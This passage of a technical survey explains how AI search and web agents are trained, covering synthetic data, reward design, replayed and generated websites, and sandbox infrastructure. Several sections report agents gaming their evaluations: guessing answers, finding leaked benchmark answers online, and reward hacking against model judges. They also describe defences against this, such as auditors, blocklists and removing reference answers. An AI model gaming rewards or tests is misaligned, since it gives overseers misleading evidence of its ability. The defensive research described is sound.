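| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| Search-R1, trained with PPO | 43.1% | 32.5% |

Untrained models did worse when they ran their own searches than when they were given retrieved passages once, so access to a search engine doesn't explain the gain. Training also helped on the five of seven question sets that the model had not practised on. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward eventually collapsed.

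Most of these questions need only a few lookups in one encyclopedia. Questions like the one about the bridge can require dozens of searches across the open web, and an untrained model would almost never earn a reward on them. Later projects therefore train the model on synthetic examples of research before reinforcement learning.

### Tongyi DeepResearch: three stages of synthetic data

Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. No human wrote any of its training questions or trajectories.

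In mid-training, the model learned to predict text that other models had written about individual research steps. In some examples, those models broke a question into parts and proposed a first action. In others, they drew conclusions from retrieved material or chose among several possible next steps. Much of this text was written without running real searches, which made it easy to produce in bulk.

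The next stage was filtered fine-tuning. Strong open models attempted difficult synthetic questions, and the team kept only high-quality trajectories. In one format, the model's context contained the whole history. In the other, it contained only the question, a running report, and the latest action and its result, much like the summary that WebGPT received at each step. More than a fifth of the examples were longer than 32,000 tokens and included more than ten tool calls.

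The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, using five tools: web search, a page reader, Python, Google Scholar and a file reader. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm was a version of GRPO that did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training on every failed attempt could make the policy collapse, so the team left out some failures, such as attempts that reached the length limit before giving an answer.

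The team began this stage with questions that the fine-tuned model solved only some of the time. During training, a separate process tested newer versions of the model on the full collection and replaced questions the model had mastered with ones it had begun to solve. The team concludes from experience that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm, but it did not publish a controlled comparison of the three.

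Even a selected sample of the questions includes one with a faulty answer key. It compares two silicon compounds and asks for the percentage increase in a bond's length and the orbital interaction that weakens most. The stored answer omits the percentage and names an interaction involving a silicon–carbon bond, which neither compound has, so a model that answered correctly would get no reward.

### Bathys and the rise in BrowseComp scores

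The standard test for these agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers but require persistent browsing. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% in September 2025. The highest score for an open search agent with a detailed account of its training appears to be 80.5%, which Chen and colleagues reported in November 2026 for their 27-billion-parameter model, Bathys.

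Bathys started from Qwen3.6-27B and first learned from the filtered trajectories of stronger models. It then went through a preference stage that used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a good or bad label for each whole trajectory. For a question $x$ and trajectory $y$, with a label $a$ of +1 or −1, training minimises

$$1 - \sigma\big(a\,(\beta d - z)\big)$$

where $d$ is the log-ratio between the trajectory's probability under the policy and under the reference model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z$ reflects how far the policy has drifted overall. The loss falls as good trajectories become more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to that drift. The bad examples included wrong answers, conclusions without evidence, and searches that continued long after the agent had found enough.

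The last stage was reinforcement learning with a method from Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, whose recipe for making questions Bathys also uses. A long search can fill the model's context several times, and each time the harness replaces the history with a summary. This splits the trajectory into segments. If training averages the loss within each segment and adds up the results, tokens in short segments count for more. The remedy is to scale the advantage of segment $k$ by its share of the trajectory's tokens:

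$$\hat{A}_{k} = \frac{L_k}{L}\,\hat{A}$$

Without scaling, each token in a 100-token segment would have three times the weight of each token in a 300-token segment. Multiplying the longer segment's advantages by 3/4 and the shorter segment's by 1/4 gives every token a weight of 1/400.

| System | Date of report | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | October 2025 | 43.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | October 2025 | 51.5% |
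| MiroThinker-1.7, open weights | March 2026 | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 85.9% |
| MiroThinker-H1 | March 2026 | 88.2% |
| SearchArt, 27B | July 2026 | 70.1% |
| Rufus-Air, 106B | September 2026 | 37.1% |
| Glasseek, 9B | October 2026 | 61.6% |
| Bathys, 9B | November 2026 | 66.5% |
| Bathys, 27B | November 2026 | 80.5% |

The scores reflect checking and retrying as well as training. Bathys checks its own chain of evidence and may try again, and MiroThinker-H1 checks both individual steps and the finished chain. Tongyi DeepResearch had at least one right answer in three attempts on 59.6% of the questions, so choosing well among attempts could have added up to 16 points without further training. Pang and colleagues list Bathys's starting model, Qwen3.6-27B, at 52.0%. The 28-point gap between the two combines the effects of training, checking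 and retrying. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of a single stage of search training, which raised their model's score from 34.2% to 37.2%.

### Where the searches run

Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia costs little to query and returns the same passages every time, but it lacks the contradictory pages, advertisements and broken links of the real web. A live search service has all of these but charges for each request. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to imitate the search engine.

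| Search environment | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | Low once built | High | Limited to the documents collected |
| Live search | A fee for each search and page | Low, because results change and services fail | High |
| Imitation by a language model | Computing time | No outages, but invented text can vary | Plausible pages that may be false |

Alibaba's team used the first two in turn. It tested its algorithm on a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, then moved to the live web for the final training. The reward rose in much the same way in both, so the fixed copy is useful for catching mistakes in the method cheaply, though similar reward curves don't prove that the model learned the same skills.

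Developers can make live search more consistent by storing results. SearchArt's environment saves the results of every query and the text of every page, so repeating a request returns the same reply. A query with one word changed still goes to the live service. The system also deletes quotation marks from queries because they often made the service return nothing. As a result, an agent trained there cannot learn to search for an exact phrase.

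ZeroSearch replaces the search engine during training with a fine-tuned model that writes useful or irrelevant documents for each query, depending on its instructions. The share of irrelevant documents grows during training, so the agent gradually learns to cope with poor results. The researchers estimate that about 64,000 queries cost $587 through a paid service for Google results and $71 in computing time with a 14-billion-parameter version of the model. Agents trained with this version did slightly better on standard question sets than agents trained with the real search engine.

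The imitator's instructions include the question and its correct answer, which helps it write a useful page even when it could not have answered the question itself. This works when one or two pages are enough to answer the question. For the question about the bridge, it would have to invent dozens of mutually consistent pages about engineers, quarries and painters, and the result on simpler questions does not show that it can.

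Fixed collections also make evaluations easier to compare. BrowseComp-Plus replaces live search with a fixed set of documents that contains human-verified evidence and misleading near-matches (*CAFE*, 2026). In *CORE* (2026), the year-old Tongyi model scored 80.1% on BrowseComp-Plus using a newer harness. This score can't be compared with the model's 43.4% on the live web because both the harness and the documents had changed.

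### Guesses, leaks and unsound research

A correct short answer doesn't show how the agent reached it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts without any tools. Across the models tested, more than half of the search queries started from an idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. People also search to confirm answers they suspect, so this is not a fault in itself, but it means that a high score may partly measure what the model already knew.

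The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer and left the search tool running. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools. The researchers treat this as a failure, since a sound agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds nothing. But an agent that drops a guess it can't confirm may also be acting sensibly, and it gets no credit for that on this test.

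The clearer evidence comes from 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them from memory. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on these questions than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both sets.

Guessing affects training too. With a reward of 1 or 0, a wrong guess earns the same reward as admitting to having no answer, so an agent that can't find the answer should always guess. Filters remove only some of the questions that can be guessed. If a model can guess an answer 10% of the time, there is a $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ chance that it fails all four attempts without tools and the filter keeps the question. Asking for an obscure name instead of a year makes guessing harder, because there are far more possible answers.

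Leaked answers are mainly a problem for evaluations. Copies of BrowseComp's questions and answers are on the web, and agents sometimes find them. MiroMind blocks the sites it knows host these copies. Pang and colleagues also block addresses and queries that contain a benchmark's name, and they scored 61.6% with these restrictions in place. New synthetic questions are safer at first, but the Glasseek and Bathys teams have published training data on Hugging Face, where later agents could find it during live search.

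A developer who wants to discourage unsound research has to check more than the answer. Chen and colleagues dropped demonstrations whose claims the retrieved pages did not support. SearchArt adds a reward for valid tool calls and another that is highest for a moderate number of turns, which discourages both answering too early and searching too long. Neither reward measures whether the reasoning is sound. SearchArt also uses a model to audit trajectories for signs of reward hacking. Its developers accept a new version of the auditor only if it catches at least 95% of known cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal trajectories.

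### Rubrics for research reports

A request to compare treatments for back pain has no single answer to store. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good report should meet, and have a model judge the report against each one. With a weight $w_k$ for each criterion and a judgment $s_k$ between 0 and 1, a typical reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

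Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to citing clinical trials, 2 to covering side effects and −1 to recommending a treatment without evidence. A report that cites trials, gets half credit for side effects and makes one unsupported recommendation scores (3 + 1 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

A fixed rubric can miss both good findings and new ways to cheat, so *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises its rubrics during training. A model searches the web and writes the first criteria for each question. It later compares the latest reports from the model being trained and adds criteria that separate the better ones from the worse, including penalties for new tricks. The system keeps the criteria on which the reports' scores differ most, because GRPO can't learn from a criterion that gives every report the same score. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed earlier open models at writing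 long reports and matched some much larger commercial systems.

SearchArt gets its report-writing tasks from published surveys. A language model reads a survey and writes a question that the survey would answer well, without revealing its title or authors. The survey serves as the reference answer, and the report should cover work only up to the survey's date. Experts wrote the reference answers, but a report that organises the subject differently may score poorly even if it is just as good.

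How closely the scores match expert opinion depends on the task. For *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of report-writing tasks, automatic scoring with task-specific criteria agreed with human experts on which of two reports was better about 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 68% of the time. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), where 262 physicians helped write the rubrics, GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether answers met the criteria had an average F1 score of 0.71 against physicians' verdicts. Both results suggest that a model can apply a rubric about as consistently as a person, though disagreement remains common.

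These studies judged reports from systems that had not trained against the judge. A policy that trains against a judge may find phrasings that satisfy it without improving the report, and the earlier agreement rate then no longer applies. Chang and colleagues saw no serious reward hacking when they used a rubric judge for instruction following, at which their model was already competent. They considered the risk greater for open-ended quality and left that stage until last.

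Agents also have much more room to improve on reports than on short answers. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests professional research, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered 52.2% of the expected content and scored lower on breadth than on depth. Changing the harness around the model DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its overall score by 11.7 points on a sample of 24 tasks.

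## Agents that operate websites: live sites, copies and simulations

Search agents mostly read the web, but many online tasks require an agent to change something. To book a table or correct an address, it has to click buttons, type into fields and submit forms. Some agents receive each page as text, in a nested list of headings, fields and buttons, and reply with an action on one of them, such as clicking "Add to cart". Others receive a screenshot and reply with an action at a screen position, such as a click at (742, 310).

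An agent that reads a page's structure doesn't have to find buttons in a picture, so even a very small text model can use this input. But because the underlying code varies widely between sites, *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gave its agent only screenshots and the address of the current page.

Training agents on live websites is difficult. The sites change without notice, and many block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. A developer can't reset a site after an agent has placed an order or posted a message, and such actions may affect other people. Sites also rarely show whether a task has succeeded. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of clicking "Add to cart". The page changes, but an outside observer can't check whether the cart now holds the right item in the right quantity.

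Researchers have long built their own sites to avoid these problems. World of Bits (2017) introduced MiniWoB, a set of very simple browser tasks, and replayed stored web traffic to imitate real sites offline. WebArena (2023) has 812 tasks on five working sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Its tasks are more realistic than MiniWoB's, and programs check the results. WebRL (2024) used sites of this kind for reinforcement learning and continually adapted the tasks to the agent's weaknesses. Kar and colleagues object that such sites cover only a handful of subjects. To get more variety, developers now collect attempts on live sites, clone real sites, build new ones from a formal description, or have a model imitate a site's replies.

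### Live sites with a model as judge

Kar and colleagues at Apple took their tasks from InstaV3, a collection of model-written tasks for 146,000 live websites. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made several attempts at each task, and GPT-4o judged each attempt from its actions and screenshots. The 51,700 attempts it accepted became the data for filtered fine-tuning. In later reinforcement learning, GPT-4o could also label an attempt "website failure" if a timeout or a CAPTCHA had stopped it. The team discarded these attempts, much as the Amazon team did when the sandbox failed.

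GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. As with SIMA 2's scorer, the accepted data can be much less reliable than that if the agent seldom succeeds. Suppose that 20% of attempts truly succeed, and that the judge rejects 12% of the successes and accepts 12% of the failures. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes is then only

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.88}{0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.12} = \frac{0.176}{0.272} \approx 65\%$$

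At those rates, about 18,000 of the 51,700 trajectories would be failures.

The 65% figure assumes equal error rates because Kar and colleagues report only overall agreement. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, 12% disagreement means the judge made 12 mistakes. If it accepted 12 failures, 20 of the 32 attempts it accepted would be real successes, or 62.5%. If it rejected 12 successes, all eight attempts it accepted would be real successes. The 65% figure is therefore close to the worst case for this level of agreement.

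The available measurements suggest that judges err in both directions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a model judge disagreed with people on 148 individual criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, though these counts are not error rates. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared model judges with experts on web tasks and found that none exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the attempts that each one accepted had failed. The judge in the example above would have 70% precision if it made six mistakes of each type. In the same study, the benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a different weakness, recognising only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

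### Making pages repeatable

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts under the same conditions, so Kar and colleagues recorded real sites. While a Qwen agent browses, their software stores every request the browser sends and the reply. During training, the software answers requests with the stored replies, without connecting to the internet.

The main difficulty is matching new requests to recorded ones. A request for search results may contain "red shoes", the current time and a temporary session code. On the next visit the time and code have changed, so an exact lookup finds nothing. The system replays each session, compares the failed requests with the stored ones to see which parts changed, and writes rules to ignore those parts. It also makes up replies for services that don't affect the page, such as visitor statistics. The team kept a recording only if an agent could complete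 the task with the network cut off, which left 15,600 recordings with tasks.

A recording covers only a small part of a site, and it is poorly suited to tasks that change stored data, such as editing a profile. The team therefore also had the coding agent Claude Code write 2,810 artificial sites. Each combines a skill to practise, such as picking a date, with one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles. Without assigned subjects and styles, the sites came out much alike. The artificial sites run locally, so an action takes 50 to 150 milliseconds instead of about 1.5 seconds, which made training 30% to 40% faster overall.

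After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with practice on the artificial sites, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on three sets of tasks on live sites. Its score rose from 28.6% to 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, from 24.1% to 34.2% on the shopping tasks of DeepShop, and from 21.8% to 33.5% on WebTailBench, which covers less common tasks. Practice on recorded sites alone gave 35.3%, 35.8% and 30.2% respectively, and the mixtures of the two that the team tried brought no further improvement.

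The artificial sites may have an unfair advantage on Online-Mind2Web because the team chose which skills to include by analysing a Qwen agent's attempts at that benchmark's tasks. This wouldn't directly explain the lead on WebTailBench. Kar and colleagues also report that at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 68.8% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, but a user would need a reliable check to identify a successful attempt.

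### Cloned sites with checks in code

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) replace the judge with a program. Their system, VeriEnv, gives screenshots of a real site to a coding agent that uses GPT-5.2. The agent writes a working copy of the site with its own database, then operates the copy in a browser and fixes the bugs it finds. Building each copy takes about 84 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

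A program with access to a site's database can look up the right answer to a task. One task asks for the first apartment in Columbus, Ohio, when listings are sorted by price, and for its lowest monthly rent. The agent can use only the web pages, but a short validation program runs the same search directly on the site's data and gets "Reed-Hill Apartments" and the rent. This confirms that the task has an answer and gives the correct answer for checking the agent's reply.

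Chae and colleagues used these checks for filtered fine-tuning on 97 sites and tested the models on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on sites not in the training data. Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%, gains of 10 and 16 tasks. In another experiment, agents trained on clones of individual WebArena sites kept improving from round to round and gained more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method that uses the original sites and a model judge.

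A program always gives the same verdict on the same result, but that verdict can be wrong. Four graduate students examined about 30 tasks and found that an agent could complete 90% of them and that 76% of the checks were correct. Weblica's model judge scored above 76% in its own comparison with people, though that study used different tasks and the sample here is small. Most of the faulty checks were wrong because resetting the database filled it with new random data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Chae and colleagues found that running the validation program again fixes this.

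### Sites built from a state graph

Wu and colleagues start with a finite state machine, a complete description of the states a site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A state $s = (p, \sigma)$ consists of a page $p$ and the values $\sigma$ of the variables that matter there, such as the chosen size or the contents of the cart. An action $a$ has an effect only if its precondition holds:

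$$T(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the state with the effect of } a \text{ applied} & \text{if } \text{pre}(s,a) = 1 \\ s & \text{if } \text{pre}(s,a) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a shop's page for a shirt starts with no size or colour selected and an empty cart, and "add to cart" requires both a size and a colour. A breadth-first search tries every path of one action, then every path of two, and so on. The shortest path it finds to a cart with a medium blue shirt has three actions: choose medium, choose blue, add to cart. If the shirt comes in three sizes and four colours, the search finds 12 such goal states, one for each combination. A language model then writes an instruction to fit each path, such as "Put a medium blue shirt in the cart". Nobody has to judge whether the path is right, because it ends in the goal state by construction.

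To turn this into training data, the team had GPT-5.1 write and check the state machines and Gemini 3 Pro build websites from them. Each button has the same identifier in the state machine and the site, so software can translate a path into clicks and keystrokes. The software replays each path on the finished site, saves the screenshots and discards any path that fails. This produced 11,663 trajectories from 29 sites at about $0.04 each, compared with $0.15 to $1.00 for those collected from real sites. About 61% of the cost was for Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out the reasoning for each step.

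Many of the paths reach the same goal by different routes, and keeping one path per task left 1,215. These paths supplied most of the roughly 16,000 steps used for training with GRPO, and the other steps were exercises in locating elements on the screen. The reward depended partly on clicking at the right coordinates. Because the search returns only paths that work, the recordings contain no mistakes, so an agent can't learn from them how to recover from one.

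The team tested the result on nine sites from the WebVoyager benchmark, chosen because they rarely blocked the agent. With at most 15 actions per task, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 5.6% to 27.4%. Training on 256 examples, less than 2% of the data, was enough to reach 17.6%, more than half of the total gain. Some of that improvement may have come from learning the required action format. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 5.5% in the same test, which suggests that the set-up was awkward for models that had not trained for it.

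### A model that imitates the site

DreamGym (2025) replaces the website with a model trained to predict how the environment would respond to each action and generate that response, as ZeroSearch's imitation search engine does for queries. The model can provide practice in situations that nobody has programmed, but its responses could also contradict the agent's earlier actions, for example by showing an empty cart after the agent has added an item.

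Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured the accuracy, token use and speed of this general approach, but did not test DreamGym itself. Their simulator that called a language model at every step matched a reference version of the site 97.1% of the time, used 22,400 tokens per episode and completed 210 episodes an hour.

They also built a simulator in which fixed rules handle scrolling, typing and moving between pages. It calls a language model only for actions that change stored data, such as submitting an order. The model proposes a change to the database, and a program rejects any change that alters the wrong fields or breaks one of the site's rules. This simulator matched the reference 96.3% of the time, used 83% fewer tokens and ran 1,820 episodes an hour. Accuracy fell to 88.2% without the program's check and to 71.5% when the simulator never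 changed stored data. Having the model generate every reply therefore added little accuracy on these sites, where most actions don't change stored data.

### Comparing results on live sites

Weblica, VeriEnv and AutoWebWorld all have results on Online-Mind2Web, whose 300 tasks cover 136 live sites.

| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6% | 39.2% |
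| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| VeriEnv | Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| AutoWebWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.2% (after eight examples) | 14.0% |

All four models improved on real sites, so the skills carry over. The rows don't show which method is best, because the models started from different levels and the teams tested them differently. Chae and colleagues left out 80 tasks on sites that blocked their agent, and Wu and colleagues removed sites that often denied access.

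Even the teams that avoided model judges in training relied on them for this test. If an agent truly succeeds at a share $p$ of tasks and the judge errs 12% of the time in each direction, its measured score is

$$0.88p + 0.12(1-p) = 0.12 + 0.76p$$

An agent that never succeeded would score 12%, and a true gain of 10 points would appear as 7.6. The judge in the AutoWebWorld test can't have been that lenient, since it passed only 1.2% of the attempts by a barely trained model. Such a model's failures are probably obvious. Judging errors are likely to be more common with a better agent, which may do everything correctly except save the form.

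### How often are generated sites broken?

Zhang and colleagues examined 500 sites written by language models, with 6,842 tasks in fields such as shopping, banking and healthcare. The average site had 12.4 faults, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be solved within the search's length limit. In one shop, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and no button could place an order, so no agent could complete the task.

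The team's repair system uses fixed rules to find broken links and invalid data, and GPT-4 agents to find contradictions and missing steps. It fixes underlying faults first and then rechecks the affected pages. The full system raised the share of workable tasks to 94.8%, compared with 53.2% for fixed rules alone. The system also used this measure to guide its repairs, which could have inflated the result. A separately written search found solutions to 92.9% of a sample of repaired tasks, and the researchers judged 91.7% of the tasks they replayed by hand to be workable.

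Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a tiny policy (fewer than 10 million parameters) to see how the faults affect training. The policy chooses among the elements in a page's structure. They tested it on other researchers' sites without further training.

| Practice sites | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
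| Repaired, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repaired sites helped clearly on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but the 2.3-point gain on WebArena in the second row is within the margin of error. The last row uses the reward

$$r_k = \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] + 0.5\,\big(\Psi(s_{k+1}) - \Psi(s_k)\big) - 0.2\,\epsilon_k - 0.01$$

where $\Psi$ is the weighted share of the task's conditions that the state satisfies, such as having the right item in the cart. $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the simulator rejected a change to the data, and the final 0.01 is a small charge for each step. Because the reward counts net progress, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly adding and removing the same item.

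Placeholder text and malformed values were the most common faults, but they had a modest effect on training. Missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms were rarer, but the trained policy's success rate fell the most when the researchers put them back into repaired sites.

Similarly, VeriEnv's coding agent failed to produce a usable copy of 39 out of 136 sites, often because the scripts to start the server were missing. AutoWebWorld's replay step removes paths that don't work on the finished site. But the language model writes the instructions after this step, so a successful replay doesn't show that an instruction describes its path correctly.

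### Qwen-UI-Agent: a full training system

Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent, which appeared in July 2026, combines many of these methods in one agent for phones, desktop computers and browsers. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a platform that runs up to 10,000 isolated sandboxes in parallel. Each browser episode starts with fresh cookies, cache and storage, so nothing carries over from earlier attempts. At the end, a program inspects the page and the saved data, so any sequence of actions that reaches the right result earns the reward.

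Coding agents fill each sandbox with consistent data, such as related emails, files and calendar entries for a doctoral student about to submit a paper. A language model proposes tasks that suit this data, and coding agents write the checks. The team then runs several different agents on each task and uses a model to judge whether the check's results match what happened on the screen. This produced about 10,000 tasks with validated checks.

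Writing and testing these checks is slow, so the team reserves them for reinforcement learning. For supervised training, a model judge selects individual steps, which can come from a failed attempt if the step advanced the task or recovered from an error. The team reports that this worked at least as well as training on whole attempts that had passed a coded check. Selecting steps also limits the harm from a wrong verdict on the whole attempt. On real phones, where programs usually can't inspect the apps' data, five model judges vote on each attempt. Their verdicts matched experts' verdicts on 92.8% of 666 attempts.

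Reinforcement learning begins with single actions, to correct habits such as declaring a task finished before submitting the form. It then moves to whole episodes, some longer than 100 steps, using a version of GRPO. As in Tongyi DeepResearch's training, the selection of tasks changes as the model improves. The system also keeps retesting tasks the model has mastered and returns them to training if its performance slips.

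The 27-billion-parameter version completed 73.6% of WebArena tasks, compared with 71.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Before running either model, the team corrected wrong reference answers and faulty scoring scripts in WebArena, so human-built sites and checks need auditing too. The corrections also make these scores hard to compare with older ones. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists the general model Qwen3.5-27B at 41.5% but does not indicate that the team ran it in its own set-up, so training may not account for the whole 32-point difference. The human score of 78.2% comes from the original WebArena paper, and people might also score higher with the corrected answers.

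## DeepSeek's sandbox platform: running environments by the hundred thousand

Alibaba's platform for Qwen-UI-Agent runs up to 10,000 sandboxes in parallel. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO, runs hundreds of thousands on a platform called DSec, which it has used for agent training from the V3.2 model to V4.1. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform works.

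Stronger isolation usually means a slower start and more memory, so DSec offers four kinds of sandbox.

| Sandbox | How it works | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | Runs one piece of code in a container that is already open, then cleans up | Contest problems, compiling, GPU kernels |
| Container | Has its own files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers | Repairing repositories, general tool use |
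| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | Security exercises, computer use |
| Full virtual machine | A complete operating system, with graphics if needed | Android apps, graphical programs |

### Bursts of demand

One unit of DSec has about 160 servers with 30,000 processor cores, and creates about 3 million sandboxes a day. Spread evenly, that would be

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 35 \text{ per second}$$

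Sandbox creation peaks at over 5,000 a second, more than 140 times the average, because a training job requests sandboxes for a whole batch at once. The largest jobs request 32,000. Creating that many would take 15 minutes at the average rate of 35 a second, but takes about six seconds at 5,000 a second. Up to 380,000 sandboxes run at the same time, or about 2,400 per server.

DSec runs several independent schedulers because a single central one could become a bottleneck during such a burst. For each new sandbox, one scheduler picks a few suitable servers at random and chooses the least busy. The scheduler's information may be slightly out of date, so the server can still reject the sandbox.

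Disk images are another bottleneck. An image holds the operating system, the project and everything the project needs, and those sampled by Huang and colleagues averaged 4 to 12 GB. The images used in one week came to more than 130 TB, far more than one server can store. Keeping local copies helps little, because the median container image served only three sandboxes in a job. Programs read only 4% to 13% of the data in the sampled images, so DSec keeps the images in shared storage, gives each server an index of the files, and fetches the contents only when a program reads them. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when the servers downloaded whole images first.

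### Packing idle sandboxes together

A sandbox does almost nothing while the model generates its next command. About 90% of DSec's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, so DeepSeek lets the total requested on each server exceed its actual capacity many times over. Servers have run stably with 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

Memory is harder to share, because an idle sandbox still keeps its files and running programs in memory. Half of the containers last longer than 17 minutes, and 1% last more than three hours. In one test, letting microVMs on a server share one copy of common files reduced peak memory use by 40%.

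Crowding can also affect the results. A chess program took 45% longer per step when other work used half of the server's capacity. Giving the program priority and keeping other work off its cores cut the slowdown to 17%. In training, a delay like this could turn a success into a timeout, so the reward would partly depend on how busy the server was.

### Amazon's simpler system

Amazon's coding agents use Sandman, which Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sandman*. Between 3 and 17 October 2026, the system created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run.

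| | DSec, one unit | Sandman |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes created | 3 million a day | 3.13 million in two weeks |
| Most running at once | 380,000 | 11,858 |
| Promises more capacity than it has | Yes | No |
| Disk images | Loaded on demand | Downloaded in full |

Sandman's peak of 11,858 came from a later test of larger jobs, with tiny sandboxes that each had a tenth of a processor core.

In sampled runs, Sandman's sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model, yet Amazon reserves their full processor and memory allowance throughout. Amazon can afford this because the sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. DeepSeek's more elaborate packing of sandboxes may matter mainly at its own scale.

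Faster sandboxes don't necessarily speed up training. Keeping sandboxes ready for grading cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but reserved 2.46 times as much processor time in total. Three paired comparisons showed no clear speed-up once training was under way.

Reliability was a bigger problem. In one group of 39 runs, only 69.5% of recorded starts obtained a sandbox, because 12 of the runs hit failures in shared cluster software and kept retrying. Grading conditions also changed the verdicts on 15 of 500 reference fixes from SWE-bench Verified, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outside network access.

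### When the training job stops

DeepSeek's GPU cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that restarting unfinished attempts from scratch would waste time and bias the data, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1% in each minute, a ten-minute attempt finishes uninterrupted about 90% of the time, and a two-hour attempt only about 30%. The model would learn to favour short attempts. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model generates it and resumes from the last saved token.

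The sandbox has to resume from the same point. In earlier versions, the harness ran inside the GPU job and stopped with it, while the sandbox survived. DSec logged every command and its result. After an interruption, the harness went back through the log and received the recorded results, so the sandbox didn't run any command twice. Repeating a command that adds a line to a file, for example, would add the line again.

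For V4.1, DeepSeek moved the harness onto DSec itself, so a restarted GPU job only has to reconnect. In the meantime, DSec freezes the idle containers and frees most of their memory. It saves each microVM's memory to a snapshot and shuts the microVM down. The next request restores the sandbox. Huang and colleagues did not include this recovery system in their experiments.

Snapshots also let agents build new environments. An agent installs a project in an ordinary sandbox and saves the disk changes as a snapshot, from which DSec can open any number of new sandboxes. Reference answers could remain among the saved files, so DeepSeek deletes leftover data first and uses separate accounts for building and training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), other agents then attempt the task, inspect it and fix any faults. DeepSeek also trains its model to construct tasks, rewarding it for making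 them difficult and correct.

### Attempts that finish late

Judging by the lifetimes of DSec's containers, about five attempts in a batch of 512 would typically take more than three hours. If training waited for every attempt to finish, many GPUs would sit idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the model whenever enough attempts have finished, while the others continue. DeepSeek now uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning.

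Short attempts finish first, so they dominate the early batches. DeepSeek discards some of them and limits how many attempts from each dataset can run at once. The model may be updated several times before a long attempt finishes. DeepSeek pauses generation during each update and continues the same attempts with the new weights, so a single attempt can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

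Training can correct for this with PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$, here a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. If the current model is twice as likely to choose the token, the token counts double. The correction becomes unreliable when ratios are large, especially if training multiplies them over a whole attempt. A thousand tokens with a ratio of just 1.01 each would give

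$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

and that attempt would swamp the rest of the batch. Clipping the ratios prevents this but can bias the update, as *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out.

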